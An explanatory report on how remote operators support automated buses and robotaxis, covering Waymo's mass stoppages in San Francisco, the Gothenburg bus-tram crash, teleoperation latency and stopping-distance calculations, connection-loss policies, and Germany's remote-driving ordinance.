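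During such a move, the automated driving system must keep looking for obstacles and helping the person moving the vehicle to stop, unless it has failed. Staff may therefore lose this help when they need it most, after a sensor has broken. An eight-metre bus also blocks the view of its far side, so a second member of staff should watch that side.

Hand-held control suits short distances. At 6 km/h, a bus takes three minutes to travel 300 metres to a lay-by and 20 minutes to travel two kilometres to a depot. If the manufacturer wants staff to drive the bus manually any faster, the regulation treats it as a "dual mode" vehicle, which has a driver's seat. Many small shuttles have no driver's seat, so they need a tow truck for longer distances.

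### Stops that create a new danger

A minimal risk manoeuvre has to end in "the safest possible place", taking account of traffic and the road. Under the regulation, braking should normally not exceed 4 m/s². A bus braking at that rate from 50 km/h stops in 24 metres, so it may end up on a crossing or in front of a fire station if the fault prevents it from reaching a safer place.

Tandon and colleagues argue that stopping reduces a vehicle's own uncertainty but can leave it in the way. They draw on a small selection of publicly reported incidents, including one with a delivery robot, in which some of the worst effects fell on people who were nowhere near the vehicle when it stopped. These incidents cannot be used to estimate how often stops cause harm.

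Suppose that an eight-metre bus stops across a tram track and needs to move 11 metres to clear it. At 6 km/h, this takes about seven seconds. But the operator first has to accept and resolve the request, which took at least 35 seconds on average in the DLR simulation. A tram at 50 km/h covers almost 490 metres in those 35 seconds.

If the tram brakes at 1.2 m/s² after a one-second reaction, it needs 94 metres to stop. On a straight street, its driver can see the bus and stop comfortably, but cannot stop in time if a bend limits the view to 60 metres. The operator should therefore call the tram control centre first, before diagnosing the fault. If the bus cannot move, the passengers have to get out on the side away from the approaching tram.

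In a tunnel, the danger is fire, because smoke collects and passengers may have a long way to walk. A bus takes three minutes to clear 300 metres of tunnel at 6 km/h, compared with 43 seconds at 25 km/h. If the fault is minor and the bus can continue, it should leave the tunnel before it stops.

The French draft rule on passenger stop requests could work against this. Unless the operator intervenes, a bus travelling at 25 km/h stops within about 208 metres of the request, so a passenger who presses the button at the entrance to a 300-metre tunnel could stop the bus inside it. To prevent that, the operator would have to cancel the request within half a minute and order a stop beyond the exit.

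By early August 2023, the San Francisco Fire Department had logged about 50 written reports of interference by driverless cars that year, according to the City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023). Incidents included cars blocking the way to an emergency, blocking a fire station's entrance or exit, and driving into an area where crews were working. In March 2026, a Waymo car stopped near the scene of a mass shooting in Austin and obstructed an ambulance. Responders eventually had to steer the car away themselves.

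A fire crew can ask the control room to move a vehicle, but this means making a phone call during an emergency. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that San Francisco's deputy fire chief, Patrick Rabbitt, said crews cannot always get through to Waymo and remote staff sometimes cannot move the car. When that happens, the crew has to move it.

Tandon and colleagues want vehicles to respond directly to the people directing traffic. They cite a system that recognised traffic controllers' gestures in about 0.6 seconds, with almost 97% accuracy. That is far quicker than any call to a control room, but the test used standard gestures in controlled conditions. The vehicle must also be able to tell a firefighter from a bystander who is waving. Until that works reliably, emergency crews need a telephone number that someone answers and a way to move the bus manually.

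### When many vehicles stop at once

San Francisco's power cut of 20 December 2025 tested both the telephone line and the remote staff. A substation fire cut off almost a third of the city, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask a person for confirmation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in already congested streets.

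Each request was cautious on its own, but a single event triggered requests from hundreds of cars. As the earlier queue calculation showed, staffing that is more than sufficient on a normal day can be far too low when requests arrive together.

Officials and journalists disagree about the size of the stoppage. The county transportation authority (SFCTA) writes in its summary of a March 2026 city hearing that more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes and attributes the figure to Waymo's data. The second version is more plausible, because 1,500 separate cars would have been half of Waymo's national fleet of about 3,000, while one car could easily have stopped several times.

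Staff had to retrieve at least 63 of the vehicles by hand, or about one in 25 if there were 1,600 stoppages. Most of the cars could therefore still drive and were waiting for an answer or for the traffic ahead to clear. Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The figures support his view, although engineers had designed the software to request those answers.

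According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The surge of requests that delayed Waymo's answers to its cars also delayed its answers to city dispatchers. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's line for emergency services and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold.

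Waymo eventually suspended the service, had the cars pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves. It has since given the cars information about power cuts, so that they need fewer checks with remote staff to cross junctions where the traffic lights are out. It also introduced a system for prioritising problems and said it had improved its staffing for large incidents. At the hearing, its representatives declined to disclose its ratio of remote staff to cars or how long its cars had blocked traffic.

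Giving the cars more context is better than hiring hundreds of people for a rare emergency, but it removes a human check at junctions where the software's confidence was sometimes low. It prepares the fleet for another power cut, but not necessarily for a flood or an earthquake. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the stoppage showed a need to regulate how companies use remote staff.

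A California law already required companies to ensure by 1 July 2026 that emergency services could reach a human operator by telephone within 30 seconds. Three days after that deadline, Waymo cars again stopped in large numbers in the traffic around the Fourth of July fireworks. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of cars became stranded in and around the Presidio. According to KQED, more than 30 were stuck in the show's only car park and blocked it for hours.

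Faster answers from remote staff would have done little for the cars with dead batteries. Tow trucks could not reach them through the traffic, and clearing them took two hours, according to a letter from the city's emergency management department cited in The New York Times' *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Waymo acknowledged that its cars had contributed to the congestion but said it had several causes.

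A bus company can learn from this to act early when a bus in a traffic jam has a low battery. A stationary bus that uses 5 kW for its heating and computers and has 10 kWh left will run out of power in two hours, or sooner if it needs some of that energy to drive away. The operator should take it out of service while it can still reach a place to park. Before a large event, the company can also station field staff and a tow vehicle inside the area that traffic is likely to cut off.

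Robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu also reportedly stopped in Wuhan in 2026. It is unconfirmed how many stopped, why, or whether remote staff could have restarted them.

Even with enough staff, operators may not be able to clear a jam by helping each vehicle separately. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out after the power cut that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. The problem would be worse for buses that share a single line. If three are standing one behind another and the last one's request arrives first, a system that answers requests in order of arrival will connect the operator to a bus that cannot move. The screen has to show the order in which the buses are standing so that the operator can start with the one at the front.

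## Delay, lost connections and remote driving

An operator in a control room sees the street after a short delay, and the operator's commands take a further moment to reach the bus. Added to the time a person needs to react, these delays make the operator too slow to help in most sudden emergencies.

### Where the delay comes from

Engineers measure two technical delays. Glass-to-glass delay is the time between an event in front of the vehicle's camera and its appearance on the operator's monitor. Motion-to-motion delay is the time between a movement of the operator's controls and the matching movement in the vehicle.

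In *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026) measured both on a research vehicle in Luxembourg. They fixed motion sensors to the operator's steering wheel and the vehicle's. When the vehicle's steering wheel began to turn, the equipment lit a small lamp in front of the camera, and a light sensor on the operator's monitor recorded when the lamp appeared on screen. On a commercial 5G network, the total delay averaged 499 milliseconds, made up roughly as follows.

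| Step | Delay |
|---|---|
| The camera captures the picture and passes it on | 120 ms (estimate) |
| Software in the vehicle prepares the picture | 39 ms |
| The picture crosses the network | 15 ms |
| Software at the desk unpacks it | 11 ms |
| The monitor displays it | 8 ms |
| The operator's wheel reports its position | 5 ms |
| Software at both ends processes the command | 20 ms |
| The command crosses the network | 10 ms |
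| The vehicle turns its own steering wheel | 270 ms (estimate) |

Provost and colleagues calculated the two estimates by subtracting the steps they could measure from the total. The vehicle was also parked, so the figures exclude interruptions that occur when a moving vehicle switches between masts.

The network accounts for only about 25 milliseconds of the 499-millisecond delay. The median total delay was 18 milliseconds longer on 4G than on 5G, and a vehicle at 25 km/h travels about 12 centimetres in that time. A company would shorten the delay more with a faster camera and faster steering than with a newer network.

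Other measurements of the picture delay are similar. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) reports that most delays were 150 to 160 milliseconds, and adds 18 to 20 milliseconds for 5G. Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues (2025), in *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving*, filmed two clocks side by side, one seen directly and one on the operator's screen. Their difference ranged from 150 to more than 300 milliseconds over 90 seconds. At 25 km/h, an operator would therefore see the bus one to two metres behind its true position.

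### Twelve and a half metres

The distance a bus covers before an operator's order takes effect is

d = v × (picture delay + human reaction + command delay).

Suppose that the picture takes 0.2 seconds, the operator 1.5 seconds and the command 0.1 seconds. The command delay is shorter than in Luxembourg because an order to stop does not have to turn a steering wheel. The reaction time is also an assumption. It is half a second longer than the French ministry's average for deciding to react, to allow the operator time to find and press the right button. At 25 km/h, or 6.94 metres a second,

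d = 6.94 × 1.8 = 12.5 metres.

The bus then still has to brake. The next table compares the operator with on-board software, assuming that the software starts braking after half a second and that the bus brakes at 4 m/s².

| Speed | Distance before the operator's order takes effect | Total stopping distance with the operator | Total stopping distance with the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 km/h | 3.0 m | 3.3 m | 1.2 m |
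| 25 km/h | 12.5 m | 18.5 m | 9.5 m |
| 40 km/h | 20.0 m | 35.4 m | 21.0 m |
| 50 km/h | 25.0 m | 49.1 m | 31.1 m |

If a child steps out 12 metres ahead of a bus travelling at 25 km/h, the software can stop the bus with more than two metres to spare, but a remote operator's order to stop arrives after the bus has hit the child at full speed.

Better equipment would change little, because even with no technical delay the bus would travel 10.4 metres while the operator reacted. The calculation applies only if the operator is already looking at the right picture. If they need five to eight seconds to take in the surroundings, as the drivers in the studies reviewed by Dix and colleagues did, the bus travels another 35 to 56 metres.

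An operator can prevent a collision only if the danger is visible early enough. At 25 km/h, the first sign of it must appear while the bus, at its current speed, is still at least

1.8 + 6.94 / (2 × 4) = 2.7 seconds

away from the point of collision. At 50 km/h, the bus must be at least 3.5 seconds away. Some dangers do give that much warning, such as a pedestrian walking towards the kerb with their eyes on a phone. But most pedestrians stop at the kerb, and an operator who braked for each of them would hold up the bus all day. By the time it is clear that this one will not stop, the operator has usually run out of time.

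### The Gothenburg crash

A crash in Gothenburg, Sweden, on 25 May 2026 shows how little time there can be to react. It does not show how well a remote operator would perform, because a safety driver was on board.

The bus was a Karsan e-ATAK with Adastec's automated driving system, the same combination as in Stavanger. It had begun carrying passengers about an hour earlier. The most detailed account comes from an internal investigation by Vy, which ran the bus. Transportstyrelsen, the Swedish transport agency, released it on 26 November 2026, and The Machine Record, an online register of incidents, summarises it.

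The bus was driving itself down Aschebergsgatan when an amphibious tour bus came the other way. The safety driver braked lightly. As the tour bus passed close to the centre line, the automated system braked hard and brought the bus from 27 km/h to a stop in 2.84 seconds. A tram following about 12 metres behind at 28 km/h struck the back of the bus at about 22 km/h. Nobody was seriously hurt, although passengers went to emergency care on their own initiative to be checked.

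If the bus slowed evenly, it braked at 2.6 m/s² and travelled 10.7 metres before stopping. The tram therefore had about 22.7 metres of track before the back of the stationary bus. At 28 km/h, it covered 7.8 metres of that for each second its driver took to react. After a one-second reaction, the tram would have had to brake at 2 m/s² to stop in time. At the 1.2 m/s² assumed in the earlier tram example, it would have needed 33 metres, including the distance covered during that second.

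On the same assumptions, the tram hit the bus about three seconds after the hard braking began. If a remote operator had been watching and had decided at once that the braking was a mistake, the order to drive on would have reached the bus after 1.8 seconds. By then the bus would have slowed to 10 km/h. The tram, if it had not yet braked, would have been about seven metres behind and travelling almost three times as fast.

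The operator would also have needed to see behind the vehicle and be confident that the tour bus would stay on its own side. Such an order is also not among the six tasks in the EU rules. But an operator could easily have caused the same crash by pressing a stop button with a tram 12 metres behind. A remote stop order should therefore let the onboard software choose how hard to brake, since it can take following traffic into account.

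The companies disagree about the cause. Karsan said soon afterwards that the crash appeared unrelated to the automated driving system, according to Sustainable Bus' *Karsan autonomous bus involved in Gothenburg tram collision*. It later argued that the system had followed its safety protocols and that the tram had been too close. Vy also thought the tram had probably been too close, but said the hard braking may have disrupted traffic. Both explanations fit the figures, since the tram was only about a second and a half behind the bus, and the bus stopped for a vehicle that was already passing it.

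Transportstyrelsen revoked the trial permit in the summer. magyarbusz.info's *Swedish Transport Authority Halts Gothenburg Autonomous Bus Project* (2026) relays the agency's reasons from a Swedish trade report. During the approval process, the agency had found deficiencies in how the bus behaved in certain traffic situations and in how well the safety driver could intervene. The company made changes, but the agency concluded from the crash that the risks remained. An investigator at the agency said that the crash contributed to the decision but was not the only reason, according to Omni's *Självkörande buss i Göteborg får tillståndet indraget efter krock*.

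Vy had identified this kind of situation in its risk assessment, and its main precaution was for the safety driver to take control in critical moments. The driver touched the brake lightly but did not take control. The precaution depended on a person recognising trouble early, and it failed even with that person in the driver's seat. This is discouraging for remote supervision, because a remote operator would have had to recognise the trouble even earlier.

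The trial was due to run until 31 July 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Self-driving bus in Sweden crashes with tram on first day*. The regional transport company Västtrafik ended it permanently in September 2026. Its development manager for new mobility, Per Nyrenius, told the trade magazine Bussmagasinet (*Slut men ändå inte för självkörande i väst*, 2026) that traffic in central Gothenburg is too complex for the technology in its present form. Västtrafik still believes in the technology and is looking for partners to test it elsewhere.

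Vy also runs the service in Stavanger, where the same type of bus was approved to run without a safety driver. Approval in one city is therefore weak evidence that a bus is ready for another.

### When the picture falls behind

Delay also varies, and its worst values matter more to a control room than its average. Fezeu, Carpenter and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks*. They drove a research vehicle about 70 times round loops of four to six kilometres in central Minneapolis, while an on-board computer sent recorded camera and lidar data to a server in the same region. They compared the results with an industry target of 100 milliseconds for each picture. This target excludes delay from the camera and monitor, so the figures cannot be compared directly with those from Luxembourg.

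With a single front camera and no added compression, 29% of the pictures missed the delay target. Strong compression reduced this to less than 0.5% but made the pictures less clear. An operator judging a lane change also needs side views. With three cameras and compression, 13% of the pictures missed the target with one streaming method and 3.6% with a method designed for video calls.

At 30 pictures a second, 3.6% is on average about one late picture every second. The late pictures matter because they come in clusters; if they were evenly spread, they would hardly matter. When the network slows down, new pictures queue behind earlier ones in the vehicle's transmitter. In one episode, the delay rose from 0.1 to 4 seconds, and such episodes could last more than 30 seconds.

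If the picture is four seconds old, a bus travelling at 25 km/h appears 28 metres behind its true position. The video may still move smoothly, so an operator might not notice the delay and could approve an overtake based on a gap that has already closed. The desk should therefore show the age of each picture, and the vehicle should reject any approval based on a picture that is too old.

Switching between masts caused some of the worst delays. Sometimes the vehicle switched to a second mast and back to the first within 15 seconds, particularly on corners. A bus company can deal with this more easily than a robotaxi company because its buses turn the same corners on every trip. It can measure the connection along the line before the service starts and avoid planning remote approvals where the video often lags.

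Lidar data are much harder to send. The detailed lidar on the test vehicle produces 277 megabits a second, while the fastest of the three networks for uploads averaged about 78. Even after Fezeu and colleagues sharply reduced the data, the median lidar scan took two seconds to arrive. The operator will therefore usually work from camera images, while the onboard software has the full lidar scan.

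### When the connection fails

A bus that loses its connection can continue, slow down or stop. The right choice depends on the operator's role in the safety concept, which is the manufacturer's account of how the vehicle stays safe. Losing the connection does not make a bus less safe on the road if the operator only answers passengers' questions, but it leaves a remotely steered bus without a driver.

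| What the service needs the operator for | If the connection is weak | If the connection is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger support and occasional requests | Continue | Continue to a suitable stop and wait there |
| Permission for certain manoeuvres | Continue, but do not begin those manoeuvres | Continue until permission is needed, then wait |
| Ability to stop the bus at any time | Slow down | Perform a minimal risk manoeuvre |
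| Remote driving | Slow down at once | Stop automatically |

The table is based on what each service loses, but the law may be stricter. In Japan, for example, a remote supervisor must end automated operation if the monitoring equipment fails, no matter how capable the bus is.

Even when a bus can drive safely without a connection, its passengers cannot reach the control room, and nobody there will see if someone collapses. The bus should therefore not run for hours without a connection. If the connection fails at the entrance to a tunnel, the bus should drive through and try to reconnect on the other side rather than stop inside.

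A bus that has just begun to overtake when the connection fails should normally finish, since stopping would leave it in the oncoming lane. If it has permission but has not yet set off, it should wait and request permission again when the connection returns. The permission must therefore define the manoeuvre clearly and have an expiry time.

The vehicle also has to detect that the connection has failed. In a simple design, the control room sends a short signal several times a second, and the vehicle acts if no signal arrives within a set time. One reason to keep this time short is that a vehicle under remote control at 25 km/h travels 3.5 metres without a driver in half a second and 14 metres in two seconds.

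A short limit also causes needless stops. Suppose 20 buses each change masts ten times an hour over a 16-hour day, or 3,200 times in total. If one change in 100 interrupts the signal for more than a second, a one-second limit causes 32 unnecessary stops a day. If only one change in 1,000 interrupts it for more than ten seconds, a ten-second limit reduces this to about three. These rates are invented, but they show why an assisted bus should have a longer limit than one a person is steering.

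A second mobile network would help, and Fezeu and colleagues briefly explored using several at once. If each network is unusable for 1% of a 16-hour day, a bus has no connection for almost ten minutes with one network, but only about six seconds with two that fail independently. Two networks rarely do, since a power cut or a tunnel can disable both.

Operators cannot see what happens while the connection is down. When it returns, they should check the cabin and the road before giving any instruction, especially if the bus has stopped. A passenger may have opened a door by hand, or someone may be standing in front of the bus to find out what is wrong.

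### What a remote driver does

A remote driver sits at a desk with a steering wheel, pedals and screens that show the views from the vehicle's cameras. The vehicle needs electronic controls that can steer and brake it without anyone on board. In the Minneapolis test vehicle, for example, a computer converts movements of a simulator's steering wheel and pedals into commands for the vehicle's systems.

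Delay affects a remote driver differently from an operator who only answers questions, because the driver has to correct the steering continuously. If the delay is half a second and the vehicle drifts left, the driver steers right but sees no effect for half a second. They may then steer further, and the vehicle swings too far right. Driving slowly helps because the vehicle covers less ground between corrections. During that half second, a vehicle pointing three degrees off course drifts about 18 centimetres sideways at 25 km/h and about 4 centimetres at 6 km/h.

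It is still uncertain how much delay is too much. *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) tested people steering a mobile robot. They first became significantly slower and less accurate when the delay rose from 200 to 300 milliseconds. This result is only a rough guide for buses, which take longer to respond than a small robot and can do far more damage.

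Provost and colleagues cite an earlier finding that performance begins to suffer at delays of 100 milliseconds and becomes unacceptable above 500. That finding comes from a 2002 study of multiplayer computer games, so it is limited evidence for road vehicles. Still, the half-second delay in Luxembourg is too long for comfortable driving by either measure.

In shared control, which Hans and Walter describe, the vehicle checks each of the remote driver's inputs against safety goals such as avoiding a collision. It overrides the driver if necessary, for example by braking for a pedestrian. This reduces the danger from delay, but only while the vehicle's sensors and software work.

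### Whether to drive a stuck bus from the control room

The best argument for remote driving is that it saves time. Suppose a bus has stopped in a traffic lane 300 metres from a lay-by, and field staff are 15 minutes away. If they move it with the hand-held control at 6 km/h, the lane stays blocked for about 18 minutes. A remote driver who needed one minute to take over could, at the same speed, clear the lane in four minutes.

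Remote driving saves more time on longer trips. A two-kilometre trip to a depot takes 20 minutes with the hand-held control, but would take a remote driver about five at 25 km/h. The remote driver could also use a street outside the operating domain.

In their 2025 paper on choosing between the two methods, Hans and Walter object that companies pick remote assistance because it is easier to add to their existing software. They argue that companies should start from the situations their vehicles cannot handle. To identify these situations, the paper uses a six-layer model of the driving environment: the road, its signs and signals, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, weather, and digital infrastructure such as mobile coverage.

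The worked example is a driverless lorry that travels between depots, mostly on motorways. If the lane markings disappear for several kilometres, a remote driver can take the lorry through the whole section, whereas an assistant can only help with one local problem at a time. A remote driver can also take over while the lorry is moving, provided the system sends the request early enough. An assistant is generally enough at a toll station, because the procedure is clear and the lorry is stationary.

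Hans and Walter acknowledge that remote driving depends much more on the network than remote assistance does. A gap in coverage that an assisted vehicle could drive through would stop a remotely driven one. In earlier work, they called the areas left between such gaps "ODD-Islands", where ODD stands for operational design domain. They suggest combining the two methods, so that the automated system drives where coverage is poor and the remote driver helps where traffic is confusing.

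The argument is less persuasive for a town bus than for a lorry. A bus uses the same few kilometres every day, so its company can prepare the software for missing lane markings or planned roadworks. Most of the remaining problems are vans in the lane or objects the software can't identify, and a remote assistant can deal with both. The strongest point that still applies is distance, since a broken-down bus may be a long way from anywhere it can wait safely.

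A bus that cannot drive itself may also be unsuitable for remote driving. If its software still works, an operator can ask it to move to a better place at up to 6 km/h without anyone steering. Remote driving is useful only when the software has failed or has reached the limits of the conditions it was designed for. After a failure, the checks that protect people from the remote driver's mistakes may have failed too. If the fault is in the steering, the brakes or the connection, remote driving won't work.

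Cameras miss areas that a person beside the bus could check, such as the space underneath it after a collision. A remote driver also cannot look after other vehicles while driving. If a 20-bus fleet made one request every two hours and each led to ten minutes of driving, this would take only five minutes of staff time an hour, but during each drive the other buses would have one operator fewer. An attacker who breaks into a remote-driving system gains access to the steering, whereas one who breaks into an assistance system can send false advice, which the software may reject. Keolis cited cybersecurity when it ruled out remote driving in Châteauroux.

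Remote driving would therefore be safest for moving an empty bus a short distance at walking pace, with somebody on the spot who has checked around and under it. But if field staff are already there, they could move the bus themselves with the hand-held control. Remote driving therefore has an advantage mainly when a bus is somewhere dangerous, such as a busy main road, and nobody can reach it soon, but a mistake would also do the most harm in those conditions.

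For vehicles approved under the EU's driverless rules, the question does not arise, because the operator in the control room may not drive them.

### Germany's ordinance

Germany has had a separate ordinance for remotely driven vehicles since December 2025. The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's November 2024 draft, *Road Traffic Remote Control Regulation* (2024), explains the ordinance's approach. The final text may not have kept every provision described here.

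Under the draft, the person at the desk is legally the driver, unlike a technical supervisor. This driver must have held a licence for the vehicle's category for at least three years and completed special training. Both the driver and the control equipment must be in Germany.

Each vehicle needs its own licence from the Federal Motor Transport Authority, and the company needs a permit for the area where it will drive. The authority that grants the area permit can require a safety driver on board or temporarily forbid the company to carry passengers. The company must also commit to an independent research project on the effects on traffic and on the remote drivers, with a final report after 36 months. The scheme is a five-year trial, which the government can extend once for another five years.

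The draft defines "travel delay" as the distance, in metres, that a vehicle covers without control because of delays in data transmission. Measuring the delay in metres makes sense because the same connection is more dangerous at higher speed. If an authority allowed two metres, for example, a vehicle with a 0.3-second delay could travel at up to 24 km/h, and one with a one-second delay at up to about 7 km/h.

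However, the measure leaves out human reaction, so a service could meet a strict limit on travel delay and still be unable to stop for a child. In the earlier example, technical delay accounts for 2.1 of the 12.5 metres. If an authority counted only the time the data spend on the network, as the definition seems to suggest, the Luxembourg figures would give a distance of less than 20 centimetres.

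A remotely driven vehicle must also be able to reach what the draft calls a low-risk condition, a standstill in the safest possible place with hazard lights on. Either the driver or the vehicle can start the manoeuvre. The vehicle may use simpler automation than a driverless bus needs, which keeps costs down but limits the places it can reach without a driver. If the connection fails on a bend, for example, a vehicle that can only brake in its lane will stop there.

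Among other uses, the ministry expected remote drivers to take over when automated vehicles reached the edge of their operating area. A German bus company that wanted to do this would presumably need a vehicle approved under national law, given the EU ban.

### The Düsseldorf Airport shuttles

Remote operators drove passenger shuttles at Düsseldorf Airport in a pilot in the summer of 2026. According to Passenger Terminal Today, the free shuttles ran on weekdays from 13 July to 28 August between the airport's railway station and the terminal area. The local transport company Rheinbahn ran the pilot with the airport, the defence company Rheinmetall and its subsidiary MIRA. The remote operators worked from a control centre on the city's EUREF Campus, and each shuttle also carried a trained safety operator who could take over at any time.

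The partners wanted to find out how reliable the system was in real traffic, how it fitted into existing transport, and whether passengers and professional drivers accepted it. What they found is unconfirmed. The most informative result would be how often the safety operators took over, and whether they did so to correct the remote driver, to compensate for a poor connection or just to be cautious. A high number of completed trips would show much less, because a safety operator on board could step in whenever remote driving failed.

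Win Neidlinger, MIRA's managing director, argues that the technology can help transport companies maintain services despite a shortage of drivers. The pilot needed two people for each moving shuttle. Without the safety operator, it would still need one, as an ordinary bus does, so continuous remote driving does not reduce the number of drivers needed for moving vehicles. It can save the time drivers spend travelling to a vehicle or waiting in one. If each shuttle stood still for half of every hour, one remote driver could alternate between two.

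The partners also want to use the technology to move vehicles inside depots. A remote driver could park one empty bus and then move the next without walking across the yard. At walking pace, the bus would stop within about three and a half metres of the first sign of danger, and the company could keep other people out of the way.
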